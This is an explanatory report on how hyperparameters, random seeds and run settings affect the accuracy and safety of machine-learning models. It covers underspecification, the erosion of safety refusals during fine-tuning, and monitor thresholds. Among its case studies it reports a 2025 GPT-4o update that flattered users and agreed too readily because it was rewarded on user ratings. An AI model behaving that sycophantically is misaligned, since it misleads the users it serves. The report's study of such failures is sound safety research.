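| 1 | 0 | 90.0% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 91.5% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 92.4% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 93.1% |

The excess keeps growing, though slowly, as the number of models increases. It probably helps explain why some settings from the longer search by Feurer and colleagues did worse on the test set.

In practice the excess is often smaller, because all the models are tested on the same validation cases and their scores share some chance variation. An unusually easy validation set, for example, raises every score without favouring any one model. If half of the variance is shared in this way, the winner's lead over the average model falls from 2.5 to about 1.8 standard deviations.

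Suppose a hyperparameter search compares 100 models whose true accuracies vary as much as the measurement errors do. The best measured accuracy is then about 3.5 standard deviations of the error above the average. On average, half of that lead is real and the other half is measurement error.

Google's guide lists three sources of luck besides the validation set: the random seed of the training run, the random choices of the search and, if the loss jumps around late in training, the exact step at which a run ends. A larger validation set reduces only the luck that comes from the validation set, and halving that error takes four times as many cases. The guide suggests running the best configuration several times with different seeds before adopting it. With 100 candidates and five repeats of the winner, this adds 5% to the number of training runs. If a developer can afford to train a model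 only once, nobody can tell how much of its result was luck.

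## Why can models with equal test scores behave differently?

A random seed is a number that sets a training run's starting weights and the order of its data. Changing only the seed can change a model's test score, but two runs can also reach the same score and behave differently in use. This problem is called underspecification.

### One data set, two rules

Suppose a model has to tell birds (+1) from cars (−1) using two features of a photograph, the shape of the object, s, and the background, g. Its output is a·s + b·g, where a and b are weights. In the training data every bird is in the countryside and every car is in a city, so s and g always equal the right answer. The loss is then ½(a + b − 1)², and all weights with a + b = 1 fit the training data perfectly and get a perfect score on any test set from the same source.

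The gradient is the same for both weights, so gradient descent always changes them by the same amount and a − b keeps its starting value. For a bird in a street, s is +1 and g is −1, so the output is a − b.

| Starting weights | Final weights | Test loss | Output for a bird in a street |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.4, b = −0.2 | a = 0.8, b = 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 (bird) |
| a = −0.5, b = 0.3 | a = 0.1, b = 0.9 | 0 | −0.8 (car) |

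Whether the model gets this bird right depends only on the seed. Unlike shuffled copies of the same network, the two models in the table compute different functions.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, distinguished underspecification from a mismatch between the training data and the world. In one of their examples of a mismatch, doctors had drawn ink marks on skin around lesions they judged cancerous before the lesions were photographed. The ink predicts the diagnosis, so a model has to use it to reach the lowest possible loss, and every retrained model will have the same defect. With underspecification, a model that uses the right features fits the data as well as one that doesn't, and retraining can produce either.

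The same problem occurs in models other than neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues also describe a standard model of epidemics, in which early infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate per day and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. With β = 0.5 and D = 4, the rate is 0.25 per day. It is also 0.25 with β = 0.3 and D = 20. Early case counts look the same in both epidemics, but at the peak the first has 15% of the population infected at once and the second has 53%.

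### Retraining with a different seed

D'Amour and colleagues tested for underspecification by training the same model several times, changing only something arbitrary, usually the random seed. They checked that the models scored nearly the same on ordinary held-out data, then compared them on stress tests, which check requirements the ordinary test doesn't cover. A stress test can compare results between subgroups, use data from changed conditions, or alter one input detail that shouldn't affect the answer.

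One case was a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The researchers started from a network already trained on everyday photographs and trained it further on retinal images from the United States and India. They repeated this second stage ten times with different random starting values. The training images came from four types of camera, and the stress test used a fifth.

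The ten models' AUROC scores varied more on the new camera than on the standard test set. Some extra variation was expected because the new camera supplied only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard test set, but D'Amour and colleagues still found significantly more variation after allowing for the difference in size (p = 0.007). Two of the models also had almost identical calibration on the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the fifth, so the reliability of the probabilities at a clinic with that camera would depend on the seed.

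The evidence from ordinary photographs is stronger because the test sets are much larger. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image network, on ImageNet with different seeds. They tested each copy on the usual test images and on heavily distorted versions of them.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
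| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

All 50 networks did far worse on pixelated images because of a mismatch. Their accuracy also varied, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, which indicates underspecification. This variation is too large to be luck with individual images, because even 50,000 independent coin tosses would give a standard deviation of only 0.22 points. A network's accuracy on ordinary images also poorly predicted its accuracy on distorted ones.

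A larger network, first trained on 300 million images, did much better on every distortion, but its results still differed between seeds. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.1 points on ordinary images and 1.9 points on images with changed contrast.

### Measuring the degree of underspecification

*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) proposed a measure of underspecification for tasks with two possible labels. Among all the models that a given network design can represent, the measure uses the largest group that have low training and validation loss but make different predictions on data from changed conditions. The degree of underspecification is the volume of this group divided by the volume of all the models. A higher value means that chance has more influence on which model training returns.

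The definition is too strict if taken literally, because it requires any two models in the group to disagree on nearly every case. With only two labels, three models can't all disagree about the same photograph, so the group could never have more than two models. In practice, Teney and colleagues instead count how many models they can train together without losing accuracy. One penalty pushes each model to rely on different features, and another keeps those features relevant to natural images. The higher the count, the more underspecified the task.

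Applying the method to questions about pictures produced three models that gave the same answers to most training and validation questions but relied on different parts of the picture. The number of models found depends on how well the penalties work, so finding only one wouldn't prove that the task has only one solution.

### A change of one part in 100,000

A new seed changes a run from the first step. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, tested how much effect a tiny change partway through training could have. They trained a language model with 76.8 million weights for 5,000 steps and saved checkpoints. A checkpoint contains the weights and the optimiser's state, which for AdamW is the running averages of past gradients and of their squares.

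The researchers made two copies of the checkpoint from step 2,000 and moved the weights of one copy in a random direction by 0.00001 of their overall size. They then continued training both copies on the same batches in the same order. After 200 steps:

- the two models disagreed about the most likely next token in 35.7% of cases;
- they gave different answers to 16.2% of benchmark questions;
- only 0.8% of the texts they generated were identical, although both models always chose their most likely token.

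In every experiment of this kind on the small model, the losses on held-out text differed by less than 0.06, compared with a fall in validation loss from 5.48 to 3.92 over the run. Disturbing the optimiser's memory instead of the weights had a similar effect.

The effect also depended on when the change happened. Models that split at step 2,000 disagreed on about 27% of top predictions 1,000 steps later, while those that split at step 4,000 disagreed on 1% to 1.5% after the same number of further steps.

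Training can amplify such a small difference in the same way that it amplifies the distance to the optimum when the learning rate is too high. In the one-weight example with a learning rate of 0.42, a gap of 0.00001 between two runs grows to more than 0.1 after 97 steps. The loss also explodes in that example, but in the language model the gap levelled off, leaving two working models that were no longer alike.

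#### Why the average loss hides it

Many of the changed predictions were near-ties. Suppose a model gives "tea" a probability of 30.1% and "coffee" 29.9%, and a small change swaps the two numbers. The top prediction is different, but the loss changes by less than 0.007 whichever word comes next. The loss rises on some tokens and falls on others, so the average over many tokens hardly changes.

Models can also get the same benchmark score while giving different answers. On 200 questions from PIQA, a test of practical knowledge with two options per question, the two models gave different answers to 28. Both scored exactly 56.0%, so 14 answers must have changed from right to wrong and 14 from wrong to right. In generated text, however, differences accumulate because one changed word alters the context for every later word.

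#### How far the result carries

The effect was much smaller in OLMo-1B, a published language model with 1.485 billion weights that Liu and colleagues trained further. After both 200 and 1,000 steps, about 2.3% of top predictions differed, as did 0.2% to 1.5% of benchmark answers. About a third of the generated texts still differed.

This doesn't show that larger models are more stable, because OLMo-1B had already been through its main training and used a peak learning rate 40 times lower. The small model also scored barely above the 50% expected from guessing on PIQA, so it probably had many near-ties between answers. A more capable model may have fewer.

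Liu and colleagues repeated the small-model experiment with only two more seeds, and the OLMo-1B results come from a single training run with AdamW. The sensitive checkpoints came at different steps for different seeds, and one seed showed a much weaker effect. They also devised a score to identify sensitive checkpoints, but the learning rate better predicted how far the two copies' updates would differ (a correlation of 0.984, compared with 0.640 for the score). Under their schedule, the learning rate at step 2,000 was about 3.7 times that at step 4,000. Much of the contrast may therefore come from the size of the updates.

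The researchers suppressed the effect by training more cautiously at sensitive times, which included lowering the learning rate. This reduced disagreement on top predictions from 35.7% to 0.83%, but it raised the final validation loss by 0.11, more than the difference in loss between the original copies. Using the size of the gradient to decide when to apply the same measures reduced disagreement about as much, to 0.76%.

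### How much of the variation is harmless?

Two models can disagree without either being worse. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (Jordan, 2023) makes a strong case that many differences in test scores between seeds are harmless noise. Jordan trained a small image network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times with the same hyperparameters. The average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points, and the highest and lowest accuracies were 1.4 points apart.

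Jordan then split the test set in half. The networks in the top quarter on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second half. Their higher scores on the first half were mostly due to luck with those particular images.

Jordan also found that whether a network misclassified one image barely predicted whether it misclassified others. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the errors were independent, 21.97% would get both right, and 21.83% did. Independent errors would give the test scores a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the observed 0.149. He estimated that the networks' true accuracy, over all possible images from the same source, varied by only 0.033 points.

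For tasks with two classes, he derived an approximate formula for the variance of test accuracy between seeds:

variance = error rate/(2n),

where n is the number of test cases. It assumes that true accuracy barely varies and that the share of networks choosing an answer matches how often that answer is right. With an error rate of 5%, the standard deviation is 0.16 points for 10,000 cases and 0.91 points for 300. Small subgroups can therefore look unstable even when true accuracy is the same for every seed.

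Average scores can be stable for larger language models too. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports benchmark averages of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three seeds of a model with 3 billion weights. In *PolyPythias* (2025), Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues compared 50 training runs of models with 14 to 410 million weights. Accuracy was generally consistent between seeds, except in two runs of the largest model, where the loss had spiked.

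Even when average scores are stable across seeds, the models can answer individual questions differently. Van der Wal and colleagues found a Cohen's κ of about 0.5 between models trained with different seeds, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If chance agreement is 25%, as with four equally common answers, two such models agree on about 62.5% of questions. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) found that changing the fine-tuning seed caused significant variation in overall scores and individual answers.

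Jordan also found cases where the differences were real. When he fine-tuned BERT-large, an older language model, its true accuracy varied by about 2.1 points between seeds, compared with 0.2 for the smaller BERT-base. For networks trained on ImageNet, the standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs but 0.257 on sketches. Jordan's evidence therefore supports treating seed variation as noise when training is stable and the new cases resemble the training data. It is also consistent with D'Amour and colleagues' view that seeds can matter when conditions change.

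### Rare cases and subgroups

Rare cases have little effect on average accuracy. If a group makes up 1% of the test cases and accuracy on that group falls from 90% to 60%, overall accuracy falls by only 0.3 percentage points. That is about twice the standard deviation between seeds in Jordan's experiment.

Models also tend to differ most on rare cases. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of language models trained from different random seeds. The models came to agree fairly well on frequent words, but they agreed less on infrequent words at the end of training than before it began, even though their average loss fell throughout. Larger models moved back towards agreement faster late in training, but the largest model tested had only 410 million weights.

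The evidence for subgroups of people is mixed. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that classifies skin conditions and compared the copies' accuracy on each of four skin types. The variation looked larger than chance would explain for only one skin type (p = 0.03). With four independent comparisons, at least one result this extreme would occur by chance about 11% of the time, and the researchers call their analysis exploratory.

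Their language experiment gives clearer evidence. They trained BERT-large from scratch with five seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 models had a test accuracy between 96.0% and 96.5%. The stress test measured the correlation between each model's use of gender and the share of women in different occupations in the United States. This correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, so models with nearly the same accuracy relied on gender stereotypes to different degrees.

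### Tuning with a score that leaves something out

A hyperparameter search that ranks models only by validation score can't choose between models that differ only in ways the score doesn't measure. In the language experiment, the rank correlation between test accuracy and reliance on gender was 0.08, so for anyone who wanted less stereotyping, picking the most accurate of the 100 models would have been little better than picking one at random.

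The search can even choose the setting that does worse on average in a new situation. In the example with birds and cars, the validation set has no birds in streets. The validation loss is 0.001 with weight decay at λ = 0.1 and 0 without it, so the search turns weight decay off. With weight decay, a and b gradually become equal, so the output for a bird in a street becomes 0, which is undecided, and the loss is 0.5. Without weight decay, the loss for a bird in a street depends on the starting weights. It is 0.08 for the first model in the table and 1.62 for the second, and its average over random starts centred on zero is above 0.5.

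Teney and colleagues conclude that validation data from the original conditions can't identify the best model for changed conditions without further assumptions. However, D'Amour and colleagues cite work in which larger models trained on more data did better on both ordinary tests and stress tests, so a large difference in test score can be informative even where a small one isn't. Some stress-test scores also follow the ordinary score more closely than others. For language models that judged whether one sentence follows from another, validation accuracy had a rank correlation of about 0.4 with scores on sentences with spelling mistakes, but only 0.07 with scores on a test designed to expose a reliance on shared words.

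More informative data can remove the ambiguity. In the example, adding one bird in a street to the training set requires a − b = 1 as well as a + b = 1, so a = 1 and b = 0. If developers can't collect such data, they can run stress tests during the search and, among models with similar validation scores, choose the one that does best on them. They then need fresh stress-test data for the final measurement, because the chosen model's score is again partly luck. They also need a separate test for each requirement, since D'Amour and colleagues found that results on different stress tests were usually only weakly correlated.

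## Do poor settings cause safety failures, and is the risk underestimated?

Chance picks the random seed, but people pick most of the other settings, and a bad choice can make a system unsafe. Four kinds of setting matter here:

- Training hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, control how training searches for weights.
- Goal weights control how much each goal counts in the total loss. They are hyperparameters too, but changing one changes what training minimises.
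- Decision thresholds and delays control when a system acts on a model's output, for instance when a car brakes.
- Run settings, such as the sampling temperature and the numerical precision, apply while a model is in use.

Evidence about one kind of setting rarely applies to another. For example, even knowing the perfect learning rate wouldn't help anyone decide how long a car should wait before it brakes.

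### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Companies that publish chatbots usually train them to refuse harmful requests. Other people then fine-tune these models for tasks such as solving maths problems, and the fine-tuned model often answers harmful requests that the original refused. This happens even when the new training data contain nothing harmful. Researchers measure it by the unsafe answer rate, which is the share of a fixed list of harmful requests that a model answers.

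In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue that poor hyperparameters often cause this loss of safety. They fine-tuned small chat models on harmless instructions and varied the learning rate, the batch size and the number of passes over the data. The table compares an ordinary fine-tuning run with the best settings they found.

| Model | Unsafe answers, ordinary settings | Unsafe answers, tuned settings | Score on harmless prompts, ordinary settings | Score on harmless prompts, tuned settings |
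|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 7 billion weights | 16.0% | 4.6% | 80.5 | 74.8 |
| Qwen, 3 billion weights | 63.5% | 13.3% | 88.6 | 80.0 |
| Phi, 3 billion weights | 49.0% | 18.3% | 82.9 | 77.6 |

Tuning removed between 63% and 79% of the unsafe answers. Smaller steps and larger batches generally helped, with extra passes over the data to make up for slower learning. But every model also did 5 to 9 points worse on harmless prompts, so part of the improvement may come from models refusing more requests of every kind. The improvement may also be slightly overstated if the researchers chose the settings using the same harmful requests they tested on, because the best result in any search is partly due to luck.

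Kim and colleagues also added random noise to a model's weights. The model's refusals disappeared at a certain noise level, while its ability to follow instructions declined only slowly. Safe behaviour therefore seems to occupy a narrower region of weights than useful behaviour, and a model that moves too far from its original weights during training loses its refusals first.

Tuning for accuracy can make a model less safe. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on seven ordinary tasks at two learning rates, one ten times the other. On most tasks, the higher rate gave better accuracy but a much larger rise in unsafe answers, so a search that ranks runs by task accuracy would tend to select the less safe run. The starting model also mattered, as one that already answered 65.5% of the harmful requests before fine-tuning became substantially less safe even at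 the lower rate. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) also reports that smaller learning rates reduced the loss of safety.

Longer training has a similar effect. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights on maths problems and, separately, on database code. The table shows how often the model gave unsafe answers.

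| Passes through the data | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 7.6% | 28.5% |
| 10 | 9.4% | 36.4% |
| 20 | 14.5% | 45.0% |

They report that task scores generally kept rising during this time, so someone watching only the task score would have had no reason to stop. Four methods for protecting safety during fine-tuning slowed the rise in unsafe answers, but none stopped it.

Other work gives mixed results on the effect of the number of passes. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, note that one earlier study found a small fall in harmful answers between one and five passes, while another found a general rise. In their own experiments, the rate of harmful answers rose or stayed level with more passes.

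Some disagreements of this kind may be due to chance differences between training runs. In the most extreme case that Fraser and colleagues found, a small Llama model fine-tuned on the same data with the same settings answered 73% of 440 unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another. If all five models they trained this way had the same true rate and each was tested on its own random sample of 440 requests, the highest and lowest results would differ by about 4.6 points on average. The models were all tested on the same requests, which should make the gap smaller still, so the seed probably made a real difference.

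A difference of a few points between two single runs is therefore weak evidence that a setting matters. The drops of 50 and 31 points that Kim and colleagues found for Qwen and Phi are too large to come from variation between runs, but their 11-point drop for Llama is less certain.

### The weight between safety and usefulness

Many methods for safer fine-tuning add a safety loss to the task loss and balance the two with a goal weight. Zhang, Ma and colleagues varied this weight on four kinds of task to find, for each, the range in which the model became clearly more useful without losing much safety. The range was fairly wide for code and narrow for maths, and for some pairs of tasks the ranges barely overlapped. A weight carefully checked on one task can therefore be a bad choice for the next.

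Without a safety loss, fine-tuning on code produced far more unsafe answers than fine-tuning on maths, yet code had the wider range of workable weights for that loss. So the task that harms safety most doesn't necessarily need the most carefully chosen weight. These ranges come from a single model, and their limits depend on what the researchers counted as a clear gain and an acceptable loss.

A weighted sum can also hide dangerous changes, because the safety loss is an average. Suppose a model refuses each of 100 harmful requests with 90% probability. Its average safety loss, the negative logarithm of that probability, is 0.105. After fine-tuning, it refuses 95 of them with 99% probability and the other five with 20% probability. The average loss falls to 0.090, although the model now usually answers five requests that it used to refuse. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) proposes limiting how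 often safety gets worse, instead of the average loss, and reports better results than with weighted sums.

Goal weights and hyperparameters can also interact. *AsFT* (2025) reports that two safeguards based on extra safety data worked only within a narrow range of learning rates, and that harmful answers rose quickly outside it. The paper's own method worked over a wider range, but its developers ran the comparison.

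### Is the trade-off fundamental?

If more usefulness always cost safety, better settings could only choose a point on the front. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, take this view and support it with theorems. They studied training on a weighted sum of the task loss and the safety loss, with a weight of λ on the safety loss. They proved that at the optimum of this sum, the task loss exceeds its own minimum by at most

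λ × the sum of P(x) × D(x).

The sum covers only inputs x that occur in both the task data and the safety data. P(x) is the share of the safety data with input x, and D(x) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two data sets' distributions of answers to x. If λ = 1, shared inputs make up 2% of the safety data, and the divergence is 0.5 on each, the excess is at most 0.01.

If the data sets share no inputs, the bound is zero. Maths problems and harmful requests have almost no inputs in common, so under the theorem a model can handle both perfectly. The theorem assumes that the network can represent all the desired answers and that training finds the exact optimum. Real training doesn't reach a known optimum, so a model can still lose safety, but the theorem doesn't imply that this loss is unavoidable. All the bounds are upper limits on the trade-off, so they don't prove that there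 must be one.

Chen and colleagues also found in experiments that a lower loss on one data set went with a higher loss on the other. The excess task loss was smallest for code, which overlapped little with the data they wanted to preserve, and this is consistent with the theory. However, they used a general instruction data set in place of safety data and measured losses instead of refusals.

By contrast, Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) conclude in *Learning to Stay Safe* that the trade-off is "not fundamental" and blame training objectives that don't adapt. Their method estimates how risky each batch of training data is. It raises the weight of a penalty that keeps the model close to the original when the risk is high, and lets the model learn the task more freely when the risk is low.

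Goel and colleagues' main experiments don't settle the question. They fine-tuned five models on openly harmful examples, after which the models answered about 97% of harmful requests. The adaptive penalty kept the rate between 2% and 9%. But such data contains no useful task to learn, so a method can succeed by learning almost nothing. A fixed penalty kept the rate between 4% and 14%, and on one model it did exactly as well as the adaptive one. Most of the improvement therefore came from having a penalty at all. They also report competitive results on useful tasks, which bear more directly on the claim.

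Zhang, Ma and colleagues provide better evidence, because they used harmless tasks and measured both task performance and safety. At each step, their method compares the gradients of the task loss and a safety loss. If the two conflict, it removes the conflicting part of the task gradient. Suppose the task gradient is (2, −1) and the safety gradient is (0, 1). Their dot product is −1, so a step that lowers the task loss would raise the safety loss. Removing the second component of the task gradient leaves (2, 0). For small steps, the task loss then falls four fifths as fast as before, and the safety loss stays the same.

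| Llama, 8 billion weights | Ordinary fine-tuning | Conflicts removed |
|---|---|---|
| Maths score | 84.9% | 84.7% |
| Unsafe answers after maths | 7.6% | 0.0% |
| Code score | 98.3% | 98.0% |
| Unsafe answers after code | 28.5% | 0.0% |

On these tasks, almost all the lost safety was avoidable with very little sacrifice. The scores don't measure whether the model refused harmless requests more often, which may have been a downside of tuning in the experiments by Kim and colleagues.

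The learning rate still matters with this method, because the loss surface is curved. Zhang, Ma and colleagues proved that each step can raise the safety loss by at most

½ × c × r² × g²,

where c limits the curvature of the safety loss, r is the learning rate and g is the length of the gradient that remains. Halving the learning rate divides this limit by four. Even if training then needs twice as many steps, the limit on the total increase is only half as large. This is one possible reason why gentler training preserves safety.

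Poor training choices thus explain much of the loss of safety on harmless data, but those choices include the training method as well as its settings. Kim and colleagues also tried keeping a running average of the weights during training. For Llama, this lowered unsafe answers to 2.5% while the score on harmless prompts stayed at 80.0, beating the best ordinary settings on both measures. A developer could have tuned the ordinary method for a long time without finding anything as good.

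### Thresholds and other settings after training

A monitor is a program that switches a system to a safe fallback, such as stopping the car or asking a person, when the model's estimated uncertainty passes a threshold. *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring* (Weiss and Tonella, 2021) called this threshold "a crucial setting". Like a detector's threshold, it trades missed errors against false alarms.

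Developers can't simply balance the two mistakes on the validation set, because the situations that will confuse the model in use are mostly unknown. Weiss and Tonella therefore set the threshold by false alarms alone. Their lenient threshold rejected about 1% of the validation images that the network had classified correctly, and their strict one about 10%. They then tested the monitors on ordinary and distorted images. These are the results for distorted handwritten digits, with a monitor that uses the network's highest class probability as its confidence:

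| Threshold | Images accepted | Accuracy on accepted images | Errors let through per 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 100% | 74% | 26 |
| Lenient | 82% | 84% | 13 |
| Strict | 48% | 96% | 2 |

With the same network in every row, changing the threshold cut the errors from 13 to 2 per 100 images, but the strict monitor sent more than half of the images to the fallback. It rejected about 9% of the correct answers on ordinary digits, close to the intended 10%, but about 38% on distorted digits. A false alarm rate measured on the validation set therefore holds only under similar conditions, just as a measured precision holds only at a similar base rate.

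Monitors depend on training hyperparameters too. One type uses several networks trained from different starting weights and treats disagreement between them as a warning, so developers must choose how many networks to train and for how long. Weiss and Tonella tried between 2 and 50 networks, trained for up to 200 passes. They proposed looking for regions where neighbouring settings give nearly the same accuracy. These regions are safer than an isolated peak, where a small change could ruin the monitor.

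The settings used to run a model can affect safety even when the model and any monitor stay the same. Fraser and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models at sampling temperatures of 0 and 0.7. The higher temperature always raised the average rate of harmful answers for the Llama models but made no visible difference for the Mistral models. A safety test at one temperature may therefore be a poor guide to behaviour at another, at least for some models.

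### What do catalogues of faults show?

Laboratory experiments show that settings can do harm, but not how often they do. Programmers' reported mistakes are one source of evidence on this. *A Comprehensive Study on Deep Learning Bug Characteristics* (Islam et al., 2019) examined 2,716 posts on the programming forum Stack Overflow and 500 bug fixes on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Incorrect model parameters or structure, together with inefficient structure, caused more than 43% of the bugs. This figure doesn't isolate hyperparameters, because both categories include the design of the network.

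The share of faults caused by settings alone would be hard to define. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, note that real faults often combine problems in data preparation, network design and training settings. If training fails only when wrongly scaled inputs are combined with a high learning rate, fixing either one might be enough, and a catalogue could list the fault under data preparation or training settings.

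Few of the reports can be checked either. Ahmed and colleagues cite a study that could reproduce only 3.48% of the deep learning faults reported on GitHub and 2.93% of those on Stack Overflow. Another team could reproduce only 52% of the faults even in curated collections.

The catalogues probably also miss the settings that matter most for safety, because people ask for help when training crashes or the loss explodes. A model can become more willing to answer harmful requests without producing an error that would prompt a question.

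Still, software researchers have long treated settings as a source of faults. Ahmed and colleagues describe DeepCrime, a 2021 tool that plants faults in training programs to check whether tests can find them. Its developers based its 35 types of fault on real ones, including an unsuitable learning rate or number of training passes.

### Three documented failures

#### A chatbot that agreed too much

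In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting this behaviour.

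This failure involved the weights given to different goals. In an invented example, an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.2 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.8. If the ratings have a weight of c, the totals are 1.0 + 0.2c and 0.6 + 0.8c, so the flattering answer has the higher total once c exceeds about 0.67.

The weights were only one cause. User ratings are also an imperfect measure of what is good for users, and none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model checked for sycophancy. The results of those tests and of a trial with users looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

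#### Servers with the wrong configuration

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that lowered the quality of answers from its Claude models in August and early September 2025. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts, affecting 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour. Another, a misconfiguration on other servers, occasionally produced characters from the wrong language, such as Thai in an English answer. The third came from a change to the code that selects the next token, which exposed a hidden error in a compiler. Differences in numerical precision between parts of the system contributed to this fault.

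These faults were in the run settings and surrounding software, and the models' weights hadn't changed. They lasted for weeks partly because Anthropic's tests didn't capture what users were seeing, and partly because privacy rules limited engineers' access to users' conversations. Anthropic described poor answers, not injuries, so this was a failure of reliability more than of safety. Still, it shows that a good test result for a set of weights may not hold on a server configured differently.

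#### A one-second delay

In March 2018, a self-driving test car being developed by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 2019), the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict her path well.

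At 1.2 seconds before impact, the system determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency action, to prevent hard braking after false alarms. Only 0.2 seconds remained when the delay ended.

The car was travelling at about 19 metres per second, so it was roughly 23 metres from her when the delay began. By a rough estimate, if it had braked immediately at 7 metres per second squared, it would still have hit her, but at about 7 metres per second. The same braking over only the last 0.2 seconds would have slowed it to about 18 metres per second.

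The delay was a poor setting, but it was only one of several problems. Uber's system was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and it switched off the car manufacturer's built-in emergency braking. The investigators concluded that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of drivers.

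The three failures involved goal weights, run settings and a delay, and none came from a badly chosen learning rate or number of passes. Three cases are too few to show how common each kind of failure is, but the evidence that training hyperparameters harm safety comes mainly from experiments.

### Do data, specification and environment matter more?

The fine-tuning experiments are strong evidence that the data matters. With ordinary settings, Kim and colleagues found unsafe answer rates of 16.0% and 18.5% after fine-tuning Llama on two popular instruction sets. On samples from a third set, the rates were 0% and 0.19%, and the model also followed instructions better. Tuning the settings had lowered the 18.5% rate only to 8.1%, so in this comparison changing the data reduced unsafe answers more than changing the hyperparameters did.

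Fraser and colleagues tested the effect of data more directly. They kept the training questions but replaced the human answers with ones the model had written. Fine-tuning then did much less damage, although the procedure was the same. They conclude that the content or format of the data seems to be the main cause of the damage.

Extra safety data can have a similarly large effect. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues added 1% safety examples to the training data. With random examples, a Llama model gave unsafe answers an average of 59.2% of the time across seven tasks. With examples chosen to fill gaps in the model's existing refusals, the rate was 13.7%. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* ranked parts of a data set by risk and found that training on the riskier parts damaged safety more at every learning rate tested. Even at the lowest learning rate, the model trained on the riskiest part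 gave unsafe answers to 13.9% of harmful requests.

But settings can deserve attention even if they have a smaller effect than data, because they are easier to change. Someone who wants a model for tax questions can't replace the training data with whatever data set is safest, but they can usually lower the learning rate with no drawback except more computing time and perhaps some loss of accuracy.

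The specification of what a system must do can matter more than either. Engineers can't tune a delay for pedestrians outside crosswalks if the design doesn't consider them, and OpenAI could hardly have tuned against sycophancy without measuring it. A change in the environment can also turn a good setting into a bad one, as happened when the strict monitor was given distorted digits. That failure required both the threshold and the changed environment, so which one to blame is partly a matter of choice.

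### Is the risk underestimated?

It can't be shown that people underestimate the risk, because no figures are available for how large it is or how large they think it is. The evidence is instead about how much attention the problem gets.

Steimers and Schneider (2022), in *Sources of Risk of AI Systems*, list eight sources: fairness, privacy, the degree of automation and control, the complexity of the task and environment, transparency and explainability, security, hardware, and technological maturity. Configuration isn't one of them, and they mention repeated runs with different settings only in passing. This is weak evidence that the risk is neglected, because they don't rank the sources by size and some settings could fall under other entries. The delay in Uber's car, for example, could fall under automation or the complexity of the environment.

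Fraser and colleagues wrote in 2025 that experiments on safety after fine-tuning usually consist of a single run with fixed settings, because computing is expensive. They added that hardly anyone had explored the effects of the learning rate and the optimiser.

Such narrow testing can lead researchers to underestimate or overestimate the risk. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues think earlier researchers may have underestimated the danger of fine-tuning on ordinary tasks, because they used low learning rates and models that were safer to begin with. Kim and colleagues think others overestimated how much safety a model must lose during fine-tuning, because they used poor settings. Both can be right, because the amount of safety a model loses depends on the settings of the run. A published figure may therefore be too low for one developer and too high for another.

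It is therefore fair to say that researchers paid too little attention to hyperparameters in fine-tuning, although several groups have varied them since 2025. The claim is harder to support for decision thresholds. Weiss and Tonella warned about them in 2021, and Uber deliberately added its one-second delay because it was worried about false alarms. Uber knew that the setting mattered but misjudged how dangerous the delay could be.

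## How can safety be argued without a known optimum?

A safety case claims that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its writers don't have to show that the system is the best possible, so they don't need to know the global optimum, which might not be safe enough anyway.

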